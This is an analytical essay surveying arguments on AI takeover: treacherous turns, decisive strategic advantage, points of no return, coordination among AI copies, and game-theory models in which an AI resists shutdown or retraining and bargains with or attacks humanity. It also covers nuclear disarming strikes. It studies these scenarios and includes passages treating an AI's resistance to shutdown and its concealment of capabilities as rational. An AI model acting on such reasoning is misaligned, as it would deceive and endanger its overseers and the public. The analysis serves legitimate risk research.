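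*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, which differ in the premises they accept. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" accept all three premises. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" agree that superintelligence could easily neutralize every opponent, but they expect its operators to keep control of it. They therefore reject the first premise, and the choice in the conclusion belongs to whoever runs the AI. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" reject the second premise, because they expect AI to do much of the work that people do now but not to produce weapons that let one side defeat all the others.

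The case for the second premise usually starts from a superintelligence's capabilities. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that it would substantially surpass people in military ability as well as in science and economics. But "probably" can cover very different odds. If an attempt would succeed 99 times in 100 whatever people did, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the AI made one. If it would succeed 60 times in 100, and better defenses could cut that to 20, people could still greatly affect the outcome. Some strategists doubt that an AI could ever be sure enough of success to rely on it. The third premise can fail because a takeover might be reversible. One that people could undo after ten years would be a disaster, but it would not settle the outcome.

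The three premises together do not settle the outcome, because an AI that would win if it moved first might still lose if people moved first. States A and B were in this position once both had ten-warhead missiles, since each could disarm the other by striking first. An AI confined to one data center might be able to take over, but only if nobody switches it off first. The outcome is settled only if people also have no way to remove the AI's advantage before it acts.

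### When the decisive moment comes

Suppose a company finishes training a misaligned AI in January and releases it in March. By September the AI could defeat all human opposition, and in December it does. People who accept most of the argument can still disagree about when the outcome was settled.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the power to take over the world. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win. Its early good behavior would therefore tell people little about what it would do after gaining that strength.

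Bostrom compared the holder of a decisive advantage to the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. The Americans may have been able to impose a world government, but they did not. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale points out that Bostrom carefully distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers a definition that includes a plausible willingness to act, so that a weapon its owner would never use does not count. That makes the term better for predicting events, but it builds into the definition a willingness that the argument about AI has to prove. Bostrom's definition leaves what the AI wants as a separate question.

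The definition may also require the winner to be safe from later attacks, which is why the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a hard takeoff, a rise to superhuman intelligence too fast for people to control, would be sufficient to give an AI a decisive advantage but is not necessary. Many early discussions had assumed that the advantage would come from a hard takeoff. An AI needs only one kind of attack that human defenses cannot handle, and enough practical skill to keep itself running afterwards. Sotala's example is an AI that is outstanding at biological warfare and only moderately good at production and logistics. Because a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, a fairly small edge in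 one field might be enough.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes an even slower route. Companies hand tasks to AI one after another because it is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes, until AI systems run large parts of society. In that case, there might be no single moment when the balance of power shifted.

A slow rise also gives people time to improve their defenses, which makes it harder to show that the AI would end up with a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to support a similar claim with historical analogies, but he later added an opening note saying that he had found a big mistake in the original argument while working on a response to critics. Sotala's argument doesn't rest on those analogies, but it requires the AI's attack to improve faster than the defense.

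Sotala later questioned whether an AI would wait until September. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs, each preparing to take over and aware that the other may act first. One of them might attack in June, despite a poor chance of success, because its chances would be even worse in July. Such an attack could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Sotala calls the ability to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths a major strategic advantage. An AI with only this lesser advantage would be extremely dangerous, but the second premise would not hold for it and the outcome would not be settled.

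### The point of no return

Kokotajlo dates the decisive moment earlier than Bostrom does. He argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning their careers around AI risk should care about the point of no return, the day when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. In the example, that day might fall in March, if nobody could recall the AI after its release, but it might also fall in January, or in some year before the company began training.

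In one of Kokotajlo's illustrations, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, AI systems are still fairly weak, but they make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In a third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

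In the second and third cases, governments could still stop the AI if they chose to, but the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer persuade them. Kokotajlo's point of no return can therefore arrive before the outcome is settled. He also allows that these people may lose their influence over several years. They would still have some influence after losing most of it, so there would be no clear date after which effort is pointless.

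Kokotajlo's main historical comparison, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, is with European conquest. He observes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He thinks the point of no return for the rest of the world had passed by 1700, long before the conquests were complete. This is a good example of power shifting before economic statistics show it, but it is weaker evidence that outcomes become fixed. Kokotajlo says only that changing course would have been much harder in 1700 than in 1500, and India and Indonesia were both independent again by 1950. He himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

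### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) about having to make AI safe on "the first critical try". In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places that try at the point when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, which is close to Bostrom's date. He reasons that from then on people are relying on what the AI wants and no longer on what it is unable to do. Developers may not know when that point arrives.

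Carlsmith also distinguishes several cases that the phrase "the AI's choice" obscures. A single AI may be able to take over alone. A group of AIs may be able to take over if they coordinate. Or many AIs may each seek power for their own reasons, without coordinating, and together leave people with no power.

This matters because the obvious defense against one powerful AI is to use other AIs against it, perhaps to guard computer networks or check its work. But if people have no other way to restrain it, all the AIs could overpower them by working together. Carlsmith thinks this situation is likely if AI development continues unabated, though people could delay it by denying AIs private ways to communicate or by relying more on tools that have no goals of their own.

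The more alike the AIs in a group are, the more alarming the conclusion becomes. Suppose a takeover needs ten AIs, and each has a 30 percent chance of being willing to join. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten are willing is about 1 in 170,000. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 30 percent.

Different AIs could still act at the same time. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or that one AI's rebellion might persuade others to join the likely winner. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one. Kokotajlo is less hopeful that divisions among AIs would help people, and notes that European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

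Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title Aaronson (2026) calls self-explanatory. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) places the decisive change at the point when there is enough superintelligence in the world to kill humanity if it tried. He argues that developers can run as many experiments as they like before then, but only on AIs that cannot win, and that a capable AI would know whether it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

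Yudkowsky takes his precedents from failed space probes, the Chernobyl reactor and the fall of France, not from nuclear strategy. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, eleven years before Germany attacked. French commanders thought German troops would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to move their own troops into position. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and France could not go back and extend its fortifications. Yudkowsky argues that a country can fight many battles and learn from some of them but still get only one try at the war.

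France recovered its independence because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States kept fighting Germany. Humanity would have no such allies, so the third premise is more plausible for an AI takeover than for the defeat of a single country.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier objected that developers will learn a great deal from trial and error before the critical try. Sam Marks, also a researcher, thought that AIs might attempt deception before they were any good at it, which would give people a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this and doubts only whether people will learn enough. The dispute is mainly about the first premise, whether developers can give an AI acceptable goals in time. Both sides could accept that, after some point, those goals will determine what happens.

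One reader replying to Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. If so, the same reasoning suggests it would probably fail. Another reader pointed out that both sides in a war may get only one try, and one of them usually wins. The German plan for the Ardennes had to work the first time, and it did. A single chance makes a task harder, but it doesn't show which side is more likely to fail, so the second premise needs separate evidence.

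### Why AI may differ from a nuclear state

The conclusion sounds odd when applied to the Cold War. Even if the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile in 1962, few people would say that this ability alone decided the Soviet Union's fate. The claim seems stronger for AI, for several reasons.

The first is that an AI may have no cities to lose. Pimpale lists several ways in which a state could escape retaliation, such as destroying the other side's weapons or sheltering its own population. An AI might escape it simply because of what it is. Sotala gives the example of engineered diseases, which can't infect a machine but which governments avoid using partly because they could spread back to their own people.

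An AI's need for electricity would still restrain it. Sotala points out that it would have to be able to rebuild after an attack, or to attack people without damaging the things it shared with them. In a comment on Sotala's essay, Vadim Kosoy adds that this protection will weaken as people automate more of the world's infrastructure. The human ability to retaliate could shrink year by year without any hostile act by the AI, unlike a Cold War arsenal.

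AIs can also copy themselves, and Rendall and colleagues think AIs could come to outnumber people as well as surpass them in ability. Copying makes a takeover harder to stop or reverse, because people would have to find every copy, just as a nuclear attacker has to destroy every silo. If they had a 99 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, independently, they would have about one chance in 23,000 of finding them all. This somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because copies need suitable computers to run, and cutting the power to a few large data centers might stop hundreds of them at once.

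Finally, people may not know that they are in a contest. Soviet leaders knew that American missiles threatened them, and they could respond by building more of their own. But a company with a useful AI has strong reasons to give it more access. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has always been right, so no employee dares to ignore it. Such an AI would control the corporation without having escaped.

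Kokotajlo thinks such an AI might only have to neutralize the opposition, which he described as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. That description is out of date. *The Problem* notes that the three most cited living scientists in the field have signed a public statement on the danger. But people can believe AI in general is dangerous without suspecting the system they use at work.

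If people can switch off an AI but don't know that they should, the outcome isn't settled, because a single discovery could change it. How much the AI depends on people therefore matters more here than whether people suspect it. If they couldn't switch it off even after learning everything about it, they could do much less to change the outcome.

### Losing and no longer deciding

"The outcome is settled" can mean that people are certain to lose, or only that they no longer decide whether they lose. The premises support the second meaning. If an AI would succeed whenever it tried, and nobody could prevent the attempt, then people survive or keep their freedom because the AI allows it, though it might allow this for centuries.

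The conclusion that people will lose also requires the premise that the AI will attempt a takeover. Conflicting goals give it a reason to try, but it may also have reasons not to. It might care about people to some extent, or it might want something it could get without a takeover. If an attempt would have a 99 percent chance of success and there is a 10 percent chance that the AI will make one, people have about a 90 percent chance of keeping control, which is a terrible position but not certain defeat.

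The two meanings can become closer over time. Carlsmith notes that other critical tries may follow the first, since developers may go on to build even more powerful systems. Suppose each new system has a decisive advantage and a 5 percent chance of using it. After 20 such systems, the chance that at least one has tried to take over is 64 percent. If developers learned enough to halve the risk with each new system, the cumulative risk would never reach 10 percent. A friendly AI with a decisive advantage might also prevent anyone from building a hostile one.

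People may also have influenced the AI's choice long before the AI makes it. Carlsmith describes alignment as getting the way an AI makes choices sufficiently right. Developers do that work during training, so in the earlier example the last important human decision may have come in January, even though the AI did not gain its advantage until September. If the training went well, the AI would harm no one when it gained that advantage.

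An AI's choice might even depend on what people do after September. If it would leave them alone in return for more computers, or attack only if they tried to shut it down, they could still affect the result. The outcome would then depend on the AI's choice, as the argument concludes, but would not be strictly settled. Human action would make no difference only if the AI were indifferent to anything people could offer or threaten.

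## The case that a powerful AI and humanity would bargain or fight

Until an AI can defeat humanity at will, both sides risk losing a war, which gives them both a reason to make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Goldstein argues that the usual worry about AI, that conflicting goals will lead to a violent struggle, overlooks that most conflicts never become wars.

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article (Salib and Goldstein 2026), gives an example in which an AI and humanity compete for the world's resources. A war would destroy 20 percent of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 40 percent to each. Both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. On this reasoning, which comes from James Fearon, war breaks out only if the two sides can't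 find such a division or can't trust each other to keep to it.

Both papers leave out AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Goldstein writes about AIs with roughly human abilities, because he thinks bargaining models no more apply to a vastly stronger AI than to people who step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein consider "moderate-power" AIs, which could do enormous damage but would run a real risk by attacking. If people considered granting rights only once AIs were much stronger than that, the decision would make no difference: "We are dead either way." The papers therefore describe the period before an AI has a disarming capability, and are compatible with the view that everything afterwards would depend on the AI's choice.

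### Why a deal might fail

Suppose that a war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources, and that people and the AI each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning it. Each then expects to get 56 percent of the original resources by fighting (70 percent of the remaining 80 percent), and no division can give both of them that much. They could still make a deal if they disagreed a little, but not if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 125 percent.

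Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and researchers cannot easily interpret what goes on inside the systems. A war would involve new kinds of weapons, and AIs might draw different conclusions than people from the same information. He recommends better measurement and AIs that analyze information more like people do. Measurement would help less if the AI hid its abilities. It might have good reason to hide them, since demonstrating how it could shut down a power grid would also show people what to repair.

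A shift in power can prevent a deal even if both sides agree about who would win today. This is the problem of preventive war described earlier, with humanity as the declining side. AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may eventually improve themselves. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. A slow enough shift would allow a deal, but companies and governments would first have to agree on the cap.

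Goldstein's third cause of war is a lack of focal points. Enemies sometimes limit a war by stopping at a border or sparing each other's cities. Each expects the other to respect the limit because it is obvious and applies to both. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare. Goldstein suggests that giving AIs some physical territory might help.

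In the simple bargaining model, though, the prospect of an unlimited war should make both sides more eager to avoid one. If a war would destroy 60 percent of the world's resources instead of 20 percent, each side could expect to gain only 20 percent of them by fighting, so the two could agree on many more ways to divide them. A lack of focal points therefore seems more likely to make a war worse than to start one.

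### A game in which attacking always pays

Salib and Goldstein begin their model with the law. An AI is the property of the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once it is replaced. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to treat everyone as a threat. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, but the rest of humanity shares the risk of retaliation.

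In the model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting down, retraining or taking total control of the AI. An AI attack is anything that could stop people from pursuing their own goals. Both sides aim for a permanent victory, because a defeated opponent that recovered would strike back. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

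| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a very simple commitment problem, since each side would gain by breaking an agreement to keep the peace.

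The threat of legal punishment would not deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down if they can, because a court could do nothing worse to it.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack is worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also define an attack so broadly that routine software maintenance can count as one. An AI that did not mind retraining, or that depended on a working human economy, might value peace much more than Salib and Goldstein assume.

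### A right not to be switched off

People could try to reassure the AI by passing a law against deleting it or changing its goals without its consent. Salib and Goldstein suppose that legal penalties would restrain the worst treatment of the AI, but that people could still "exploit" it by making it work almost entirely for them. Under such a law, the AI could either attack or obey.

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
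|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

People do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. The AI expects this, and obeys because obedience is worth 1,500 and rebellion only 1,000. With these numbers, the right prevents a war. But the peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

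Small changes to the numbers can also make the arrangement fail. The AI will fight unless it gets more than 1,000. People must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, which gives it a reason to attack. The right only moves value from people to the AI, so both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to share. Salib and Goldstein point out that they cannot both hold if an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth only 3,999, because the two sides need more than 4,000 between them.

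They conclude that no version of the right could produce a safe equilibrium in that case, but this is true only if each side must choose a single move. If the sides can randomize between moves and the right is worth 1,200 to the AI, the game has an equilibrium in which the AI attacks about one time in six, which is still unsafe but much better than certain war.

Their more serious objection is that the AI would have little reason to believe the promise. People have to give something up for every protection, so they would always be tempted to withdraw it. If they expected the AI to become more powerful, they would also have a reason to attack while they could still win.

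### Trade instead of protection

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and their interests often differ from their customers'.

A contract solves a small prisoner's dilemma. Without one, a buyer and a seller each do best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get from an honest exchange. If a court can penalize cheating so that its payoff is only 2, both sides do better by keeping their word.

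People and AIs could not sign a contract not to fight, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own purposes. At present its owner could forbid the bargain or take the proceeds, and the AI would have no remedy. Salib and Goldstein use Portugal as a warning of what happens without secure property. The Inquisition there could seize a merchant's assets, including money he owed to others, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

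A trade worth 3 is no match for an attack worth 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and the game looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade makes both sides richer, unlike a right not to be switched off, so people have a selfish reason to respect the AI's rights. But the matrix makes trade look rather better than it should, because an attacker gets 5,000 in total even after years of trading, as if the attack canceled its earlier profits. If the attacker could keep those profits, only future trade would matter, and an AI that expected fewer than 1,667 more trades would do better to attack.

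Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance after each trade that no more will follow. The expected number of trades is then 1,000, so peace is worth 3,000, which is still less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but with a discount this large, no number of trades would make peace worth more than an attack. Their figures are only illustrative, but the argument requires both sides to value the distant future highly and to expect trade to continue into it.

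Evidence from human societies gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could expect to eliminate the other in a single strike and take everything it owned, which is what tempts the sides in the model.

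Salib and Goldstein would give AIs some rights, but not rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. They think these would make people less safe, because an AI could use them to gain power quickly or in secret. They make no strong prediction about political rights. Goldstein is more favorable to political rights in his own paper, where he suggests that AIs could become citizens of existing countries or have their own democratic state.

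### When both sides would rather not fight

In Salib and Goldstein's payoff matrix, an AI that expects people to trade should trade, but one that expects them to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Peace and war are both stable outcomes. Salib and Goldstein recognize this when they call the game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but they sometimes write as if trade would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other side did.

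A similar danger could exist even if people had given AIs no rights. People and an AI might each strike first out of fear, although both would rather cooperate. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma.

The first matrix becomes a security dilemma if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth only 2,500, perhaps because the attack would wreck power stations the attacker wanted to use. Peace is still worth 3,000, so neither side wants to attack an opponent it knows to be peaceful. But a side that stays peaceful gets nothing if the other attacks. With these numbers, the AI should keep the peace only if it is more than two-thirds sure that people will too.

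Reassurance could prevent this war. If people raised the AI's confidence that they were peaceful from 50 to 80 percent, it would no longer have a reason to attack. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would not help, because the AI does better by attacking whether people are peaceful or hostile. Reassurance would even make an attack more tempting, because attacking gains the AI 2,000 if people are peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) but only 1,000 if they are hostile.

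For the proposal to work, trade must therefore make peace worth more than a successful attack, and each side must believe that the other will choose peace. Large gains from trade make mistrust much less dangerous. If trade were worth 5,001, the AI would have to be 99.9 percent sure that people would choose peace before it could safely trade, but it would need to be only about 17 percent sure if trade were worth 10,000.

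Salib and Goldstein argue that people should grant the rights early, while AIs are too weak to threaten anyone. People could force weak AIs to work for them, so sharing the proceeds would be a costly sign that they meant to cooperate. This would be more convincing than a promise people made only once they were frightened.

But Salib and Goldstein also expect people to unite against AIs after a serious attack, whatever rights they had granted. They offer this as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early. But it also gives an AI reason to doubt that its rights would last, since another AI's crime might end them. Early rights would also do little to reassure people about the AI, because an AI that planned to attack later would trade honestly too while it was weak.

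### Whether AIs would act as one

Both models treat "AI" and "humanity" each as a single party. Nations are also made up of many people, but they have governments that can start a war and sign a treaty. A collection of AIs might have no equivalent.

Goldstein replies that AIs might build a government in stages. They might begin by going on strike at companies they worked for, then pool money for research that benefited them all. They could hold votes online, set up police forces to protect each other, and eventually collect taxes. He also thinks they could fight without a government. Most modern wars are civil wars, and AIs with few rights inside existing countries might rebel as an oppressed ethnic group does. They might fight as guerrillas, or take over a weak state and use it as a base.

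Salib and Goldstein suggest that there may be only one important AI at first. It could run as millions of copies, but if the copies had the same goals and could coordinate, they would act as one decision-maker. The first company to build such an AI might also attract so much investment that nobody would fund a rival.

These replies explain how AIs might fight together better than they explain how AIs might keep a peace. A guerrilla movement can start a war even if no one in it can end it. If a hundred AIs each had an independent 1 percent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 percent, even if most of the AIs were content with their contracts. After an attack, people would have to decide whether to punish one AI or treat all of them as enemies.

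Humanity is also made up of many parties with different interests. In the first matrix, people as a whole get 3,000 from peace, but the company that owns the AI decides whether to shut it down. The company may do this even when peace would be better for everyone else, because it gets most of the benefit of a shutdown and bears only a small part of the risk. Salib and Goldstein think law is useful largely for this reason. A law cannot compel humanity as a whole, but it can set rules for companies, judges and police, and most of them will usually comply.

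### Whether people would still have anything to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something the other wants. People own land, energy and computers, but they can sell those only once. After that, they would have only their labor to sell, and the AIs might do every job better.

That need not make human labor worthless. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and use its chips for more valuable work.

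This works only if people don't use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI that was short of energy might do better to take the world's supply, even if it then had to do every job itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case. They hope that a more capable AI would find new sources of energy and be short of chips instead, but they give no strong reason to expect this.

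Trade might also fail long before human labor became worthless. If both sides knew roughly when that would happen, each would have a reason to attack before then, and even sooner to avoid being attacked first. Humans would have more reason to attack early if their chances of winning were also falling.

The rights might even make the eventual war worse, because an AI could use its earnings to become stronger. Suppose people would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 5 percent chance after the AI had grown rich. To improve people's chances of staying in control, the rights would have to prevent war altogether at least 58 percent of the time. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking because in their model war is almost certain without the rights. Granting the rights looks less attractive if people and AIs are in a security dilemma, where they might have kept the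 peace without them.

To limit the danger, the proposed rules would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human supervision or to invest in weapons and political influence. An AI that broke these rules would face a penalty based on how much the violation helped it escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. An AI with property and contracts would have a reason to care about the penalty because it would have something to lose.

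Their argument may also apply for a while after an AI becomes able to win. They say the AI's choice depends on whether victory would be worth more than continued trade, so an AI that was sure of winning might still hold back if a war would destroy things it needed. They suggest that people could make victory less worthwhile by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. People would need those chips less than the AI would. The system would give humanity a kind of second-strike capability, but it would deter the AI only as long as the AI needed new chips and could not disable the system first.

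## The case that no AI could rely on a disarming strike

The idea that an AI could defeat all human opposition assumes that superior technology can reliably disable an opponent's means of resistance. Many nuclear analysts doubt that anyone could do this to a well-protected arsenal, however good their AI. An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survived. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that AI could help with each of these but is unlikely to make any of them reliable.

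James Fearon, whose work on bargaining appeared earlier, reaches a similar conclusion about everything from current systems to superintelligence in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that if critics can assume the AI has any power that physics allows, no defense will look good enough. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin toss, so a state that moved its weapons at random would keep some secrets.

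### What a 95 percent strike leaves

Winter-Levy says that if a strike destroyed 90 percent of Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons, the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. Even a more successful strike would leave the attacker open to retaliation. China has hundreds of missiles. If state B had 300, each with one warhead, and state A destroyed 95 percent of them, 15 would remain.

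Even with as many interceptors as the United States has, A would probably fail to shoot all of those down. The United States has 44, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by Govind Pimpale. If A fired three at almost every missile, one or two of the 15 missiles would still get through on average, and A would have only about a one-in-five chance of stopping them all. If each missile also released four convincing decoys, A would have 75 objects to shoot at, and about ten warheads would get through.

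These averages make the attack look safer than it is, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, which survive or sink together. If B has six submarines at sea and A has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one escapes.

To avoid any retaliation, A must destroy all 300 missiles. If each missile independently has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, A's chance of destroying them all is about one in five million. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, A would need about a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each one.

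A also has no good way to find out how effective its strike would be. Fearon points out that an air traffic system is complicated too, but it runs every day and its operators can learn from its faults. Nobody can practice destroying another country's nuclear forces. An attack with 1,000 steps works about 90 percent of the time if each step fails once in 10,000 tries, but only about 37 percent of the time if each step fails once in 1,000. Designers can't use a simulation to tell these cases apart unless they already know the failure rates. Winter-Levy notes that the attacker can't even test its malware on the real network, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war.

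This is a strong argument against expecting A to strike with impunity, but a weaker one against the claim that a partial capability would help A in a crisis. The interviewer thought that destroying 295 of 300 missiles might matter a great deal, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that American policy has long reflected that view. He thinks technology can't determine how much damage is unacceptable, which leaves the old disagreement between Nitze and Jervis unresolved.

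### Cheap engineering and the search for hidden weapons

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work that makes military hardware costly. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and missile defenses in enormous numbers, while its rival still paid the old prices.

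Submarines are the hardest targets. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Pimpale proposes combining several imperfect sensors. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and lasers might find one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. Winter-Levy replies that such drones can't operate for long and have limited ways to communicate secretly, and that a defender could sabotage sensors or broadcast recordings of submarines that aren't there.

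During the Cold War, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. So a submarine force can be exposed for years before its owner adapts. But according to Winter-Levy, the Navy's advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike.

Missiles on trucks look easier for AI to find, since the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But the defender can cheaply put netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the trucks faster. It can also use AI to deceive the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also argues that combining so much uncertain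 sensor data may be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

Pimpale avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that the attacker strikes in peacetime, when it would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Lieber and Press's model of an attack on Russia does the same. This is the most favorable case for his argument, and a worried defender could make the strike harder by keeping more of its force on the move.

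### Missile defense and command systems

Even Pimpale does not expect the strike to destroy every weapon. In his longer essay, he says missile defense "makes the whole scheme viable" and imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. For comparison, Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

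Pimpale's case therefore depends on costs. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which puts the defense at a disadvantage. If AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defense would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts only about a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons about equally expensive.

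Even a tenfold reduction in costs is a lot to expect. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. A satellite's star tracker, for instance, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker must recover research and testing costs from a few sales. He also thinks military projects have more paperwork to automate than commercial ones.

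Even if interceptors were very cheap, B would still have other ways to retaliate. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing partly because of American missile defenses. He thinks a state that lost faith in its missiles might hide weapons near its enemy's cities in advance.

The two sides are closest on command systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten them, and the most uncertain. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but might confuse them or delay a decision. A delay of a few minutes could matter, because missiles launched from submarines near the coast might arrive in less than ten minutes. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known cyber operations have mostly disappointed people who expected strategic results,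 though AI is likely to change some of the reasons for this more than others.

Even silencing the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to launch if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to retaliate automatically if the Soviet leadership was gone. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect more countries to adopt such measures if they think AI threatens their arsenals. They also consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous because an accidental or unauthorized launch becomes more likely.

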